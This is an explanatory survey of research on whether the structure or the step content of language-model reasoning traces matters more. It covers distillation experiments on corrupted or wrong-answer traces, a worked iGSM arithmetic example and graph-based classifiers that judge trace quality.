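# Does the structure of a reasoning trace matter more than the content of its steps?

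## What structure and content mean in a reasoning trace

A reasoning trace, often called a chain of thought, is the text a language model writes between a question and its final answer. The practice began with prompting. Around 2022, researchers found that models solved more problems when the prompt led them to work step by step. Reasoning models now write long traces without such prompts. In *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025), a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's traces averaged 144 sentences on hard mathematics problems.

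In a reasoning trace, a model splits the problem into parts, derives results, abandons some attempts and checks others. The structure of the trace is how these steps are organised. Its content is the numbers, facts, operations and wording in each step. Researchers disagree about which matters more for the quality of the reasoning, partly because they use the terms differently.

### How models learn to write long traces

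Two training methods, often combined, produce long traces. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check. Each attempt gets a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise, according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero this way, adding a reward for following a set format. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* that a reward for correct answers does not depend on the trace's content. It favours any text that helps the model reach correct answers, even if that text is not a correct derivation.

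Distillation trains a student model on traces written by a teacher model. Given a question x, training adjusts the student's parameters to make the teacher's trace r and answer y more probable. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) does this by minimising −Σ log p(y, r | x), summed over the training examples. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words), so the formula treats a digit the same way as a "therefore" and does not separate structure from content. The pipeline in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) alternates fine-tuning with reinforcement learning: fine-tuning on thousands of example traces, reinforcement learning, fine-tuning on selected outputs, then reinforcement learning again.

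Many companies show users only a summary of the trace. For this reason, *TRACES* (Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues, 2026) studies open models, whose full traces anyone can read.

### What counts as a step

A step is one move in a reasoning trace, but researchers have no agreed rule for dividing a trace into steps. Most start a new step at every blank line, according to *Reasoning Jury* (2026). Bogdan and colleagues divide traces into sentences, because a paragraph can contain several moves. Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningFlow*, also split a sentence if its clauses serve different purposes. They divide "Therefore, x should be 17, but I should double-check" into a calculation and a plan to check it. Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought*, split at transition words such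 as "However" and merge fragments shorter than 100 characters. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, used a language model to split a trace wherever it backtracks, reflects or otherwise departs from a linear argument. But a language model's divisions can vary from run to run, and *Reasoning Jury* warns that the model may also alter the text.

How we divide a trace into steps affects what counts as structure and what counts as content. Suppose one paragraph contains a result, a doubt and a correction. Splitting the trace at blank lines makes the correction part of a single step's content, while splitting it at sentences makes the correction a separate step that revises an earlier one, and therefore part of the structure.

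### A worked example

No program can reliably check a trace in ordinary prose. The benchmark iGSM avoids this difficulty by generating artificial grade-school arithmetic problems. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, built it to train small models from scratch on problems that had never been on the internet. The generator first draws a dependency graph, with arrows pointing to each quantity from the quantities needed to compute it. It then writes one sentence for each stated quantity, shuffles the sentences and adds a question. To avoid errors from calculating with large numbers, Ye and colleagues used arithmetic modulo 23, which keeps only the remainder after division by 23, so 21 + 18 gives 16 instead of 39.

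The generator also controls how many operations a problem needs. In the medium setting, models train on problems of up to 15 operations. Test problems in the same range are in distribution, and those with 20 to 23 operations are out of distribution, meaning they are unlike the training problems.

Puduppully and colleagues give a small example problem about a salt marsh. Each manatee has as many salivary glands as each salt marsh has manatees. Each manatee has 18 ilea (parts of the intestine). Each estuary has 2 walruses. Each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than each manatee has ilea. The task is to find how many organs a salt marsh has. The reference trace has five steps, and each gives a quantity a one-letter name.

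| Step | Quantity | Computation (modulo 23) | Earlier steps it uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | ilea per manatee | 18 | none |
| A | manatees per salt marsh | 3 + w = 3 + 18 = 21 | w |
| Q | salivary glands per manatee | A = 21 | A |
| m | organs per manatee | Q + w = 21 + 18 = 16 | Q, w |
| z | organs per salt marsh | A × m = 21 × 16 = 14 | A, m |

The graph of this trace has one node for each step and six arrows, which run from w to A and m, from A to Q and z, from Q to m, and from m to z. The graph leaves out the walruses because nothing in the question depends on them. The problem doesn't mention m or z, so a solver has to work out that a manatee's organs are its ilea plus its salivary glands, and that the marsh's organs are that total times the number of manatees. Each step after the first needs the one just before it, so the steps can go in only one order, though many other iGSM problems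 allow several.

Since every quantity has a name and a definition, a program can compare a trace with the problem step by step. Puduppully and colleagues call a trace valid if it meets four conditions:

1. Every name it uses has a definition earlier in the trace.
2. Each definition uses exactly the inputs that the dependency graph prescribes.
3. The arithmetic is right modulo 23.
4. The trace ends by defining the quantity in the question.

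The program compares the final answer with the true one separately, so an invalid trace can still end in the right answer. A valid trace can also end in a wrong answer, because the program doesn't check the operation that joins two inputs. For example, writing Q − w instead of Q + w would wrongly give 3 organs per manatee and 17 per marsh, but the trace would still be formally valid. Validity also differs from usefulness, which is whether writing the trace helps the model reach the answer, and from faithfulness, which is whether the trace records the computation that produced the answer. Puduppully and colleagues make no claim about faithfulness.

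### Four changes to the example

A perturbation is a deliberate change made to a trace to see what effect it has. The simplest perturbation of the manatee trace is a false product. If the last step reads 21 × 16 = 15, the trace fails the arithmetic condition and the answer is wrong, but all six arrows and the order of the steps stay the same, so only the content has changed. A structure-only evaluation, which uses a trace's graph or its sequence of step types but not its text, would receive the same input as before.

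If every sentence stays as it was but the step for m moves ahead of the step for Q, each equation is still true, but the trace fails because m uses Q before Q is defined. This change affects only structure, and some graphs cannot represent the result. Banfi and colleagues and Lee and colleagues annotate arrows only from earlier steps to later ones, so their graphs cannot include the arrow from Q to m.

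A check added at the end might read, "21 × 16 is 336, which is 14 × 23 plus 14, so 14 is right." The original steps and the answer stay the same. The graph gains a node, with arrows from A, m and z, and the sequence of step types gains a verification. This is the usual name for a step in which the model checks an earlier step or its answer. Under a strict reading, the longer trace would fail the fourth condition because it no longer ends by defining the quantity in the question, even though everything in it is true.

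The smallest change is also the hardest to classify. If the step for m reads A + w instead of Q + w, every number in the trace stays the same, because A and Q both equal 21, and the final answer is still 14. By the definition of a dependency graph, this is a change of structure, though it looks like a change of content because only one letter in one step differs. An arrow from A to m replaces the arrow from Q to m, and no later step uses Q, so Q could be deleted without affecting the answer.

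The program rejects this trace because it compares the names of the inputs, not their values. The problem sets Q equal to A, so the substitution is arguably sound mathematics. It would be unsound if the two numbers were equal only by accident, but the program treats both cases alike. Puduppully and colleagues class the fault as semantic, meaning that the step is well formed but false, or wrong for the problem at hand. The altered trace has an orderly graph of its own, again with six arrows, and the error can be found only by comparing that graph with the one the problem requires.

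### Three levels of structure

At the coarsest level, structure is the split into subproblems. The question about the marsh has two parts, the number of manatees (w and A) and the number of organs in each (Q and m). The last step multiplies these two numbers. The iGSM trace doesn't include a statement of this plan, but a trace in ordinary prose often does, such as "First I need the number of manatees". Lee and colleagues label sentences of this kind as planning, and draw a "decompose" arrow wherever a broad plan leads to a finer one.

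Dependencies between steps show the structure in more detail. The manatee trace has 1.2 arrows per step, a little below the averages of 1.3 to 2.0 that Lee and colleagues found across five models and three kinds of task. iGSM problems come with the correct arrows. In prose the arrows must be inferred, and both Lee and colleagues and Banfi and colleagues mostly use language models to judge whether one step draws on another.

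Researchers can also measure dependence inside the model. Bogdan and colleagues block the model's attention to one sentence and record how much its predictions for each later sentence change. Lee and colleagues tested whether such measurements could recover the arrows in their own graphs of competition mathematics traces. The measurements did no better than a rule that links each step to the steps just before it. A reader therefore can't safely infer from the text which earlier steps the model relied on to write a given step.

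The sequence of step types records only what kind of move each step makes, such as planning, deriving, checking or backtracking. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (Li, Xi and colleagues, 2026) uses four types: propose (branch to a new idea), deduce, verify and backtrack. Bogdan and colleagues use eight, and Belkhiter and colleagues use thirteen. The sequence is informative for long traces. On the same set of problems, Li, Xi and colleagues found that 33.3% of the steps from DeepSeek-R1 proposed a new idea, compared with 22.5% of those from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The sequence gives almost no information about the manatee trace, because it is five derivations in a row and doesn't change when A + w replaces Q + w.

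Researchers also sometimes differ on whether similar words count as structure or content. Li, Cao and colleagues treat "wait" and "but" as content, and remove sentences containing such words to test how much content matters. Li, Xi and colleagues count steps containing "Perhaps" or "Alternatively" to estimate how often a trace branches, which is part of its structure.

### Three questions behind "matters more"

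The claim that structure matters more than content may be about what a student model learns from training on reasoning traces. Researchers study this by altering the traces, training a student on them and testing it on new problems. Li, Cao and colleagues, for example, replaced digits with random ones in some training sets and shuffled the steps in others.

Someone who evaluates traces instead wants to know what distinguishes a good trace from a bad one. "Good" can mean that the trace reaches the right answer, that it is valid, or that it uses few steps. Banfi and colleagues train a classifier to predict whether the final answer is right from dependency graphs without any of the text. Such a predictor is useful in best-of-N selection, which samples N traces for a question and keeps the one that a scoring method ranks highest.

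The claim can also be causal, about which parts of a trace change the answer if someone alters them during generation. Bogdan and colleagues had their model continue 100 times with a given sentence in place and 100 times from just before it. They then compared the final answers, counting only those continuations from before the sentence that replaced it with one of different meaning. Sentences that plan, or that express doubt and backtrack, had larger effects than calculations. Yet when they interrupted the model after each sentence and made it answer at once, calculations shifted the answers most. They suggest that earlier sentences may already have determined that a calculation would come, so that it has a large effect on an immediate answer and little on the final one. The taxonomy in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) likewise includes calculations with so little influence that changing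 their numbers often leaves the final answer unchanged.

Evidence on one of these questions does not settle another. Training on traces that contain the false product 21 × 16 = 15 may not harm a student model, because it could already multiply. The classifier of Banfi and colleagues cannot detect the error. But a model that has just written 15 in the last step of its own trace will most likely give 15 as its answer. A feature that predicts wrong answers also does not necessarily cause them. If tangled graphs tend to accompany wrong answers, the difficulty of the problems may be producing both, in which case a tidier graph would not correct the answers.

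## The case that models learn structure rather than content from example traces

Some researchers think that a student model learns little from the content of the steps in its training traces. In their view, the student already learned its mathematics in pretraining and lacks only the ability to organise a long search that uses it. The traces teach it how to split up a problem, when to try something else, and when to go back and check. If they are right, a student should tolerate false statements in its training traces much better than steps in the wrong order. Li, Cao and colleagues tested this in a February 2025 preprint subtitled "Structure, not content, is what matters!"

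### The experiment behind the claim

Li and colleagues collected 4,618 traces with correct final answers from a teacher, the open reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview, on hard mathematics problems. They made altered versions of this set and trained a fresh copy of the student, the chat model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on each version with the same settings. They tested the student on four sets of mathematics problems: MATH500, OlympiadBench, and the American school competitions AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. They report that it averaged 56.7% before training and 66.3% after training on the unaltered traces.

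To test whether content mattered, the researchers trained the student on an equal number of traces that ended in wrong answers, and it still averaged 63.1%. They also replaced digits in the correct traces with random ones, which can produce statements such as "1+1=3". With 70% of the digits replaced, the student averaged 62.0%. When they instead removed all sentences containing phrases such as "wait" or "let me check", which GPT-4o-mini had picked out, it averaged 63.0%.

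To test structure, the researchers divided each trace into steps and shuffled them, deleted them, or replaced them with steps from correct traces for other problems. Each replacement step made sense on its own, but a step about combinatorics might appear in the middle of a geometry solution. When they changed every step, the student model averaged 56.1% after shuffling, 49.5% after deletion and 44.5% after replacement.

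| Change to the traces | 20–33% altered | 50% altered | 67–70% altered | All altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits overwritten | 64.5 | 64.2 | 62.0 | 2.7 |
| "Wait" sentences removed | 62.3 | 65.9 | – | 63.0 |
| Steps shuffled | 62.3 | – | 57.2 | 56.1 |
| Steps deleted | 62.3 | – | 53.5 | 49.5 |
| Steps replaced | 63.7 | – | 52.0 | 44.5 |

Damaging a trace's structure hurts more than damaging its content only when the damage is heavy. Student models trained on traces with a third of the steps shuffled, deleted or replaced did about as well as those trained on traces with wrong digits. Replacing two-thirds of the steps lowered scores by 14 points, while overwriting a similar share of digits lowered them by four.

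Small differences in the table mean little. Removing a fifth of the "wait" sentences gave a lower score than removing all of them, which suggests that chance can move the average by a few points. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and most of the drop in the average from wrong-answer traces comes from the student solving nine of those problems instead of twelve.

The average of 56.7 for the untrained student is also doubtful. Its four scores (84.8, 16.7, 67.5 and 47.6) average 54.2, the figure Li and colleagues give elsewhere in the preprint. Against this lower baseline, full shuffling left the student slightly better than before training instead of slightly worse. Deleting or replacing every step still left it worse.

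The effect of content can look small or large depending on the comparison. Training on traces with wrong answers lowered the score by 3.2 points, which looks minor next to a score of 66.3% but is between a quarter and a third of the 10 to 12 points that correct traces had added. Overwriting 70% of the digits erased between a third and nearly half of that gain.

The student trained on wholly random digits averaged 2.7%, far below the result of any change to structure. The way digits were replaced may explain why the collapse is so sudden. A random digit matches the original one time in ten, so when 70% of the digits are overwritten, the correct digit still appears in 37% of places and each of the nine wrong digits in only 7%. A student that learns these proportions will still find the correct digit the most likely. When every digit is overwritten, all ten are equally common, and the student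 learns to write numbers at random. On this reading, the student does learn numerical content from the traces, and the milder corruption leaves enough of it to learn from. It is separately disputed whether the perturbations isolate structure from content at all.

### How the students wrote after training on damaged traces

The students reproduced the disorder in their training traces. Over 92% of responses from students trained on shuffled steps opened with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", although there was nothing yet to reconsider. These responses also referred to calculations and cases that had never appeared. Responses from students trained on replaced steps might contain a "Case 2" without a "Case 1", or suggest a different approach when none had been tried.

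These responses were long and contained many reflective words. On AIME 2024, the student that trained on fully shuffled traces averaged 18,054 tokens and 210 reflective words or phrases per response, compared with 13,088 and 143 for the student that trained on intact traces. The student that trained on traces with every step replaced, however, apparently no longer wrote more on harder problems. It wrote about 5,300 tokens on AIME problems and about the same on the much easier MATH500, whereas the student that trained on intact traces wrote nearly four times as much on AIME as on MATH500.

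Deleting steps is a less clean test. The teacher's responses end with a written-up solution after the trace, which Li and colleagues left unchanged in all the structural versions. With every step deleted, the student therefore trained only on short, correct solutions, and its AIME responses averaged 620 tokens. Li and colleagues accept that shorter responses may explain part of the lower accuracy. They also trained the student on short solutions from NuminaMath, a public dataset, and its average score on the four benchmarks fell to about 44%. They conclude that a student needs examples of how to recover from errors and dead ends as well as correct solutions.

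### The published version

The paper appeared in November 2025 at EMNLP, a natural language processing conference, under the title *Language Models Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*. The published version dropped the subtitle about structure and content, and its abstract made a weaker claim. According to the preprint's abstract, "the content of individual reasoning steps has minimal impact". According to the published abstract, training on examples with incorrect content "still leads to significant performance gains". The published claim compares the student model with the same model before this training, and no longer implies that training on incorrect content works nearly as well as training on correct content.

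The claim about structure also changed. In the preprint's abstract, shuffled or deleted steps "significantly degrade accuracy". In the published abstract, traces with these changes "yield smaller improvements or even degrade performance". This fits the results better, since student models still improved when only a third of the steps were out of order. A new phrase also limits the finding to fine-tuning on small amounts of data.

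The body of the paper changed less. Li and colleagues still list among their contributions that structure is critical "rather than the content of individual reasoning steps". Their discussion and graph of the random-digit results now stop at 70%, so both omit the collapse to 2.7%. They also say they trained with a single run, which is another reason not to read much into differences of two or three points.

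### Wrong solutions with good habits

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (March 2025), Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues studied particular habits of reasoning. They trained two models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, with the same reinforcement learning on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started out poor at the game, but Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama about 30%. Even before this training, Qwen's traces contained more checking, backtracking, setting of subgoals and working backwards from the target than Llama's.

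To test whether these habits caused the difference, Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 Countdown traces in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet displayed chosen habits, then repeated the reinforcement learning. When the traces included backtracking, Llama improved about as much as Qwen had. It did equally well when all the traces ended in wrong solutions. When the traces were the same length but filled with placeholder tokens, it scored 30% to 35%, so length alone did not produce the gain.

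This early result came mostly from one game and two small models. After training on the examples, Llama also went through reinforcement learning that rewarded every correct solution, which gave it a chance to unlearn any false arithmetic the examples had taught it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that habits of checking and backtracking prepare a model for reinforcement learning, but much weaker evidence about what a model learns from wrong traces alone.

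In December 2025, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues tried Countdown without the reinforcement learning in *Shape of Thought*. Three student models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters reached 16% to 21% accuracy after training on traces with wrong answers, and 34% to 38% after training on traces with correct ones. The researchers point out that Countdown requires an exact sequence of operations. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, training on wrong traces worked slightly better than training on correct ones. Wrong traces raised the accuracy of one student, Gemma-2-2B, by 11 points over training on human-written solutions, while correct traces raised it by 9.

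Chandra and colleagues attribute the value of wrong traces partly to their wording. A student model learns more easily from text that resembles its own output, and model-written traces resemble that output more than human solutions do. When they had a model paraphrase correct human solutions without adding details, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy on MATH500 rose from 30% to 37%. Training on a model's own correct traces gave only 34%. Wording is an alternative to the structural explanation, because the paraphrase is supposed to preserve the solution and change only how it is worded.

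Resemblance can't be the whole explanation either. Chandra and colleagues also generated traces full of invented formulas and false lemmas. These resembled the student's own output about as closely as the correct traces did, judging by its loss at the start of training. Yet Gemma-2-2B solved only 8% of MATH500 after training on them alone, against 12% with no training. It reached 18% with a quarter of such traces mixed into a correct set, compared with 23% for the correct set alone.

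Ordinary traces with wrong answers are far less damaged than these. Chandra and colleagues read ten closely and found only minor problems in six. Of ten traces with correct answers, four were fundamentally flawed. In one of those four, the model had to count the ways to choose four courses from six when English and at least one mathematics course are compulsory. It counted some selections twice, but its total, 3 + 3 + 3 = 9, happened to be correct. Filtering only by final answer keeps this trace but discards a sound argument with a slip in its last line.

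### Correct and incorrect traces compared across subjects

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, returned to the comparison with more student models and subjects. They had Qwen3-4B write 16 traces for each of 3,000 mathematics problems. Of the 48,000 traces, 22,222 ended in the correct answer and 25,778 in a wrong one. They trained one copy of each student only on the correct traces and another only on the wrong ones. They then tested the students on eight benchmarks, five in mathematics and three covering general knowledge and reasoning, graduate-level science, and programming.

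| Student | Maths: untrained | Maths: correct traces | Maths: wrong traces | Other subjects: untrained | Other subjects: correct traces | Other subjects: wrong traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 6.9 | 26.5 | 25.9 | 17.1 | 23.5 | 23.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 19.1 | 42.8 | 43.2 | 27.4 | 37.3 | 38.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.1 | 39.2 | 38.0 | 23.7 | 34.7 | 34.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.5 | 29.2 | 26.7 | 25.7 | 32.2 | 31.3 |

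Averaged over the student models and two training methods, the wrong traces gave 94.7% of the improvement in mathematics that the correct traces gave. The table shows results for the standard method, with which Llama achieved only 79% of that improvement. In the other subjects, the differences were small and went in both directions. For instance, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 31.5% in science and 28.8% in programming after training on wrong mathematics traces, compared with 29.6% and 29.4% after training on correct ones.

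This is stronger evidence than the wrong-answer result of Li and colleagues, because the pattern recurs across four students and with a teacher from another model family. But the errors were mostly mild. Yu and colleagues give the example of a model computing 8/4 × 12/8 × … × 2008/2004, where nearly everything cancels to leave 502. The model spotted the cancellation and carried it out correctly, but numbered the factors from 2 instead of 1 and got 503/2. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that many of their wrong traces are nearly correct like this one, and that their result applies more to local slips than to a complete breakdown of reasoning. This is consistent with the much worse results from traces with invented formulas and false lemmas.

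### Whether the student already has the knowledge

Yu and colleagues distinguish between a trace's factual knowledge, which includes the calculations, and its reasoning behaviours, such as splitting up a problem and sustaining a derivation over a long text. Their explanation, the Behavioral Hypothesis, is that distillation mainly teaches the behaviours, which the student then uses to organise what it already knows.

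Li and colleagues trained their student model with both full fine-tuning and LoRA, which adjusts only a small set of added parameters. Earlier research had found that LoRA performs much worse than full fine-tuning on tasks that require new knowledge. But with 7,000 reasoning traces, LoRA reached 40.0% on AIME 2024 and 86.6% on MATH500, compared with 33.3% and 87.8% for full fine-tuning. Li and colleagues took this as a sign that the student was learning patterns of reasoning and few new facts.

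Yu and colleagues tested the idea more directly by training students on problems they could already solve. They gave Qwen3-14B-Base eight attempts at each problem in a large collection and kept the 643 problems it solved at least seven times. The same filter left 444 problems for Qwen3-8B-Base. They then sampled enough traces per problem to match the amount of training text in the set of 3,000 randomly chosen problems. The students improved nearly as much as they did from the random set. New answers can hardly explain that improvement, but the traces contained worked mathematics as well as good habits, so a student might have learned to apply a method more reliably without learning any new fact.

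The variety of problems also made little difference. Student models learned about as much from 500 problems with 128 attempts each as from 16,000 problems with four attempts each.

Yu and colleagues also tested Qwen3-4B-Base on the problems used in its training. After training on wrong solutions to these problems, the model's accuracy on them rose from 13.1% to 34.6%, close to the 36.4% it reached after training on correct solutions. If it had memorised the wrong solutions, it should have repeated their answers, so it had evidently not stored the traces as facts about those problems.

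Training on science questions gave similar results. Qwen3-4B-Base's mathematics score rose from 19.1% to 44.6% after training on correct science traces, and to 43.7% after training on wrong ones. Both scores are slightly higher than the 42.8% it reached after training on correct mathematics traces. The gain therefore depended little on the traces' subject, as the hypothesis predicts.

Yu and colleagues also draw support from a comparison of two training losses. Standard training minimises −log p for each token of a trace, where p is the probability that the student gives to that token. Some researchers prefer to minimise −p. The two are related by

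∇(−log p) = (1/p) ∇(−p),

so the standard loss puts much more weight on tokens that the student finds unlikely. For a token with a probability of 1%, the factor is 100. Yu and colleagues argue that in long traces many of these unlikely tokens begin a new attempt or a correction, and that a student that fails to learn them loses the thread.

The results partly fit this account. On short traces, which averaged 426 tokens, minimising −p beat the standard loss by 14 points for Qwen2.5-7B. On long traces, which averaged 9,062 tokens, the same student reached 17.0% with −p and 46.4% with the standard loss, and its responses with −p averaged about 29,000 tokens. But two Qwen3 students also lost accuracy with −p on long traces, and their responses were shorter than with the standard loss. Yu and colleagues didn't measure which tokens the students had failed to learn, so the link to backtracking remains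 a conjecture.

### Unfiltered traces in Hint Tuning

Similar evidence came from an attempt to make reasoning models write less. In *Hint Tuning*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) gave a chat model the opening part of a reasoning model's trace as a hint. They looked for the shortest hint that led the chat model to the right answer, and trained the reasoning model to write only that much. If no hint was enough, they kept the whole trace, even if its final answer was wrong.

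This gave them 1,000 training traces, and 421 of these had correct answers. After training on all 1,000, the model solved 50.0% of AIME 2025 and 53.3% of HMMT 2025, another school competition. After training on only the 421 correct traces, it solved 43.3% and 33.3%. Fan and colleagues conclude that traces with wrong answers still teach a model how to divide up a problem, check its work and correct itself. They add that filtering by answer removes many of the long, exploratory traces on hard problems, the most useful ones for learning to handle such problems.

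The sets differ in size as well as correctness, and there was no unfiltered set of 421 traces for comparison. Size may not matter much here, since Fan and colleagues found little difference on AIME 2024 between training another student on 200 examples (50.0%) and on 1,000 (52.5%). Chance is a more serious concern, because each competition has 30 problems and the gaps amount to two problems on AIME and six on HMMT. In their main results, which average 16 attempts at each problem, the full method scored 59.4% on AIME 2025 and only 32.7% on HMMT 2025, with what appears to be the same student. With that HMMT score, the advantage of unfiltered traces on HMMT disappears. Training on the unfiltered set also lowered the AIME score from 73.3%.

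Fan and colleagues also argue from the tags that mark off parts of a trace. Replacing meaningful tags with random words gave 56.6% on AIME and 43.3% on HMMT. They infer that separating the parts matters but the meaning of the tags does not. Removing the tags reduced the AIME score to 26.7%, but the HMMT score was again 43.3%. With so few test problems, these results only weakly support a general claim about structure.

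### The steps that students write

All of these comparisons score students by their final answers or, for programming, by whether the code passes its tests, so they don't measure the quality of the students' own steps. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) audits the effect of distillation on those steps, using medical questions. Excluding steps that the audit could not classify, the share of wrong steps rose from 22.1% to 37.5% on the 784 questions that the student answered correctly both before and after distillation, and from 49.4% to 74.8% on the 207 questions that it got wrong both times. A student can thus get better at reaching answers while the content of its reasoning gets worse.

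## The case that structure tells good traces from bad ones

Someone who judges a finished trace often has no answer key, and checking a hundred steps takes expertise or a strong model. If traces that reach right answers are organised differently from traces that don't, a program could tell them apart without using their text. Several groups have tested this by converting traces into trees or graphs and training a classifier to predict from that structure whether the final answer is right.

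### From text to graph

Banfi and colleagues applied their method, CoT2Graph, to traces from three open reasoning models. DeepSeek distilled two of them, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, from R1. The third, Xiaomi's MiMo-7B-RL, was trained directly with reinforcement learning. The questions came from GPQA, a graduate-level multiple-choice test in physics, chemistry and biology, and the broader MMLU-Pro.

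Cutting at transition words gives an average of 62 steps for each GPQA trace from the smaller DeepSeek model. A small language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then receives the problem and two of the steps, and chooses one label for how the earlier step contributes to the later one:

- inference, if the later step follows directly from the earlier one
- background, if the earlier step supplies facts or assumptions that the later one uses
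- observation, if the later step comments on the earlier one
- meta-reflection, if the later step plans or checks the reasoning
- repetition, if both steps express the same thing
- none

The labeller also rates the strength of the link from 0 to 10. It does this for every pair of steps, and a 62-step trace has 62 × 61 / 2 = 1,891 pairs.

Next, the program merges repeated steps into one node, with all their arrows to and from other steps. It merges about 11% of steps in this way. Merging can create a loop even though every original arrow ran forward. Suppose step 8 repeats step 5, and arrows run from 5 to 6 and from 6 to 8. After merging, one arrow runs from the combined node to step 6 and another runs back.

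The classifier receives six numbers for each node and none of its text. In the manatee trace, the step for m is the fourth of five, with two incoming arrows and one outgoing. Its numbers would be its position (4), its position as a share of the trace (0.8), its counts of incoming and outgoing arrows, each divided by the number of steps (0.4 and 0.2), the difference between the two counts (1), and the incoming count divided by one more than the outgoing count (1). The classifier also receives the label and strength of each arrow.

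A graph neural network, the type of classifier used here, passes information along the arrows. In each round it updates the numbers of every node i:

h_i′ = σ(Σ_j α_ji W h_j)

Here h_j is the list of numbers for node j, and the sum covers node i and every node with an arrow to it. W is a matrix of learned weights, and σ is a fixed nonlinear function. The shares α_ji add up to 1 and depend on both nodes and on the label and strength of the arrow. After two rounds, each node's numbers reflect nodes up to two arrows away. The network averages these numbers over all nodes and turns the average into a probability that the answer is right.

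CoT2Graph developed from LCoT2Tree, a method Jiang, Liu and colleagues presented in *What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?* (2025). In LCoT2Tree, the language model DeepSeek-V3 condenses a trace into a numbered sketch of its main steps. A program splits the full trace into "thoughts" at phrases such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". DeepSeek-V3 then matches each thought to steps of the sketch and labels it as continuing, exploring, backtracking or verifying. A thought that moves on to a later step becomes a child of the thought before it, while one that returns to an earlier step starts a new branch. Each node in a tree can have only one parent, so the tree cannot show that m in the manatee trace uses both Q and w.

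### How well the graphs predict the answer

Banfi and colleagues compared three predictors on GPQA. The simplest used only the length of the trace.

| Model that wrote the traces | Length alone | LCoT2Tree | CoT2Graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek distilled, 7B | 65.9% | 68.2% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek distilled, 14B | 57.6% | 62.9% | 65.4% |
| MiMo-7B-RL | 61.4% | 63.0% | 64.8% |

CoT2Graph was the most accurate for all three models, beating length by 3.4 to 7.8 points and trees by about two. The lead over trees is uncertain because each test used only 100 traces. Banfi and colleagues averaged over 11 ways of dividing the data, but for the 7B model the standard deviation between divisions was 2.3 points for graphs and 2.8 for trees.

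Accuracy can also be misleadingly high when one outcome is much more common than the other. Banfi and colleagues therefore report macro F1 as well, which averages separate scores for detecting right and wrong traces. Random guessing scores about 50. CoT2Graph scored 62.0 for the 7B DeepSeek model, 58.2 for the 14B model and only 51.5 for MiMo, so the graphs gave little usable information for MiMo.

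The signal carried over between models fairly well. A classifier trained on MiMo's traces scored 60.7 on the 7B DeepSeek model's traces, and one trained on the DeepSeek traces scored 50.0 on MiMo's. Banfi and colleagues attribute the difference to MiMo's traces having richer structure, which they think teaches a classifier more. But in each case, a classifier trained and tested on the same model's traces scored only about 1.5 points higher. A simpler explanation is that MiMo's traces are hard to classify whatever the training data.

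Jiang and colleagues had found a similar advantage over length across five reasoning models and four benchmarks. Half of the traces in each set were right, so guessing would be 50% accurate. Averaged over the benchmarks, predictions from length alone were 67% to 72% accurate, and predictions from trees were 71% to 77% accurate. The gain was 7 to 15 points on MMLU-Pro but always below two points on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, where length alone already gave 76% to 85% accuracy.

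### Choosing among several traces

A predictor could succeed just by detecting hard questions, where wrong answers are more common. Best-of-N selection is a better test because all the candidate traces answer the same question.

Banfi and colleagues sampled five traces per question from the 7B DeepSeek model on MMLU-Pro. A trace chosen at random was right 43.2% of the time, and at least one of the five was right for 68.3% of questions. Choosing the trace with the best graph raised accuracy to 54.5%, which is 45% of the possible improvement over random choice. Two reward models, which score the text itself, reached 50.8% when scoring the whole response and 47.1% when scoring its steps. Combining the graph score with the model's uncertainty about each token raised accuracy to 56.1%.

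The graph score therefore reflects more than the difficulty of the question. But it beat the best method without a graph by 2.9 points, or about five questions if the scores cover only the 180 questions held out for testing.

Majority voting, which takes the most common final answer and ignores the rest of each trace, is a strong baseline. Jiang and colleagues tested it on competition problems from MATH that a model had failed at least twice in ten attempts. For a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, choosing the trace whose tree scored highest gave 66.0% accuracy, voting gave 80.4%, and voting weighted by tree scores gave 82.5%. For QwQ-32B, the weighting did not change the voting result. Agreement between answers was much more useful here than the shape of a single trace. Voting is less practical for code, because two correct programs can differ in every line. On LiveCodeBench, choosing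 by tree gave the DeepSeek model 61.5%, compared with 56.9% for choosing the shortest response.

### Early plans and overloaded steps

Banfi and colleagues also used GNNExplainer to find which parts of a graph the predictions depend on. This method gives each node a weight between 0 and 1 and looks for the smallest weights that preserve the classifier's prediction. For traces correctly classified as right, the weight was concentrated in the first 20% to 25% of the steps. The researchers read these steps and found that they mainly formulated the problem and planned how to split it up. Many later steps drew on them.

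When the classifier correctly judged a trace wrong, the weight shifted to the middle of the trace and to steps with many incoming arrows. Each of these steps merges several lines of reasoning, background facts and earlier checks. Correct traces tended to spread this work over more steps. Wrong traces were also more often plain chains with no explicit plan.

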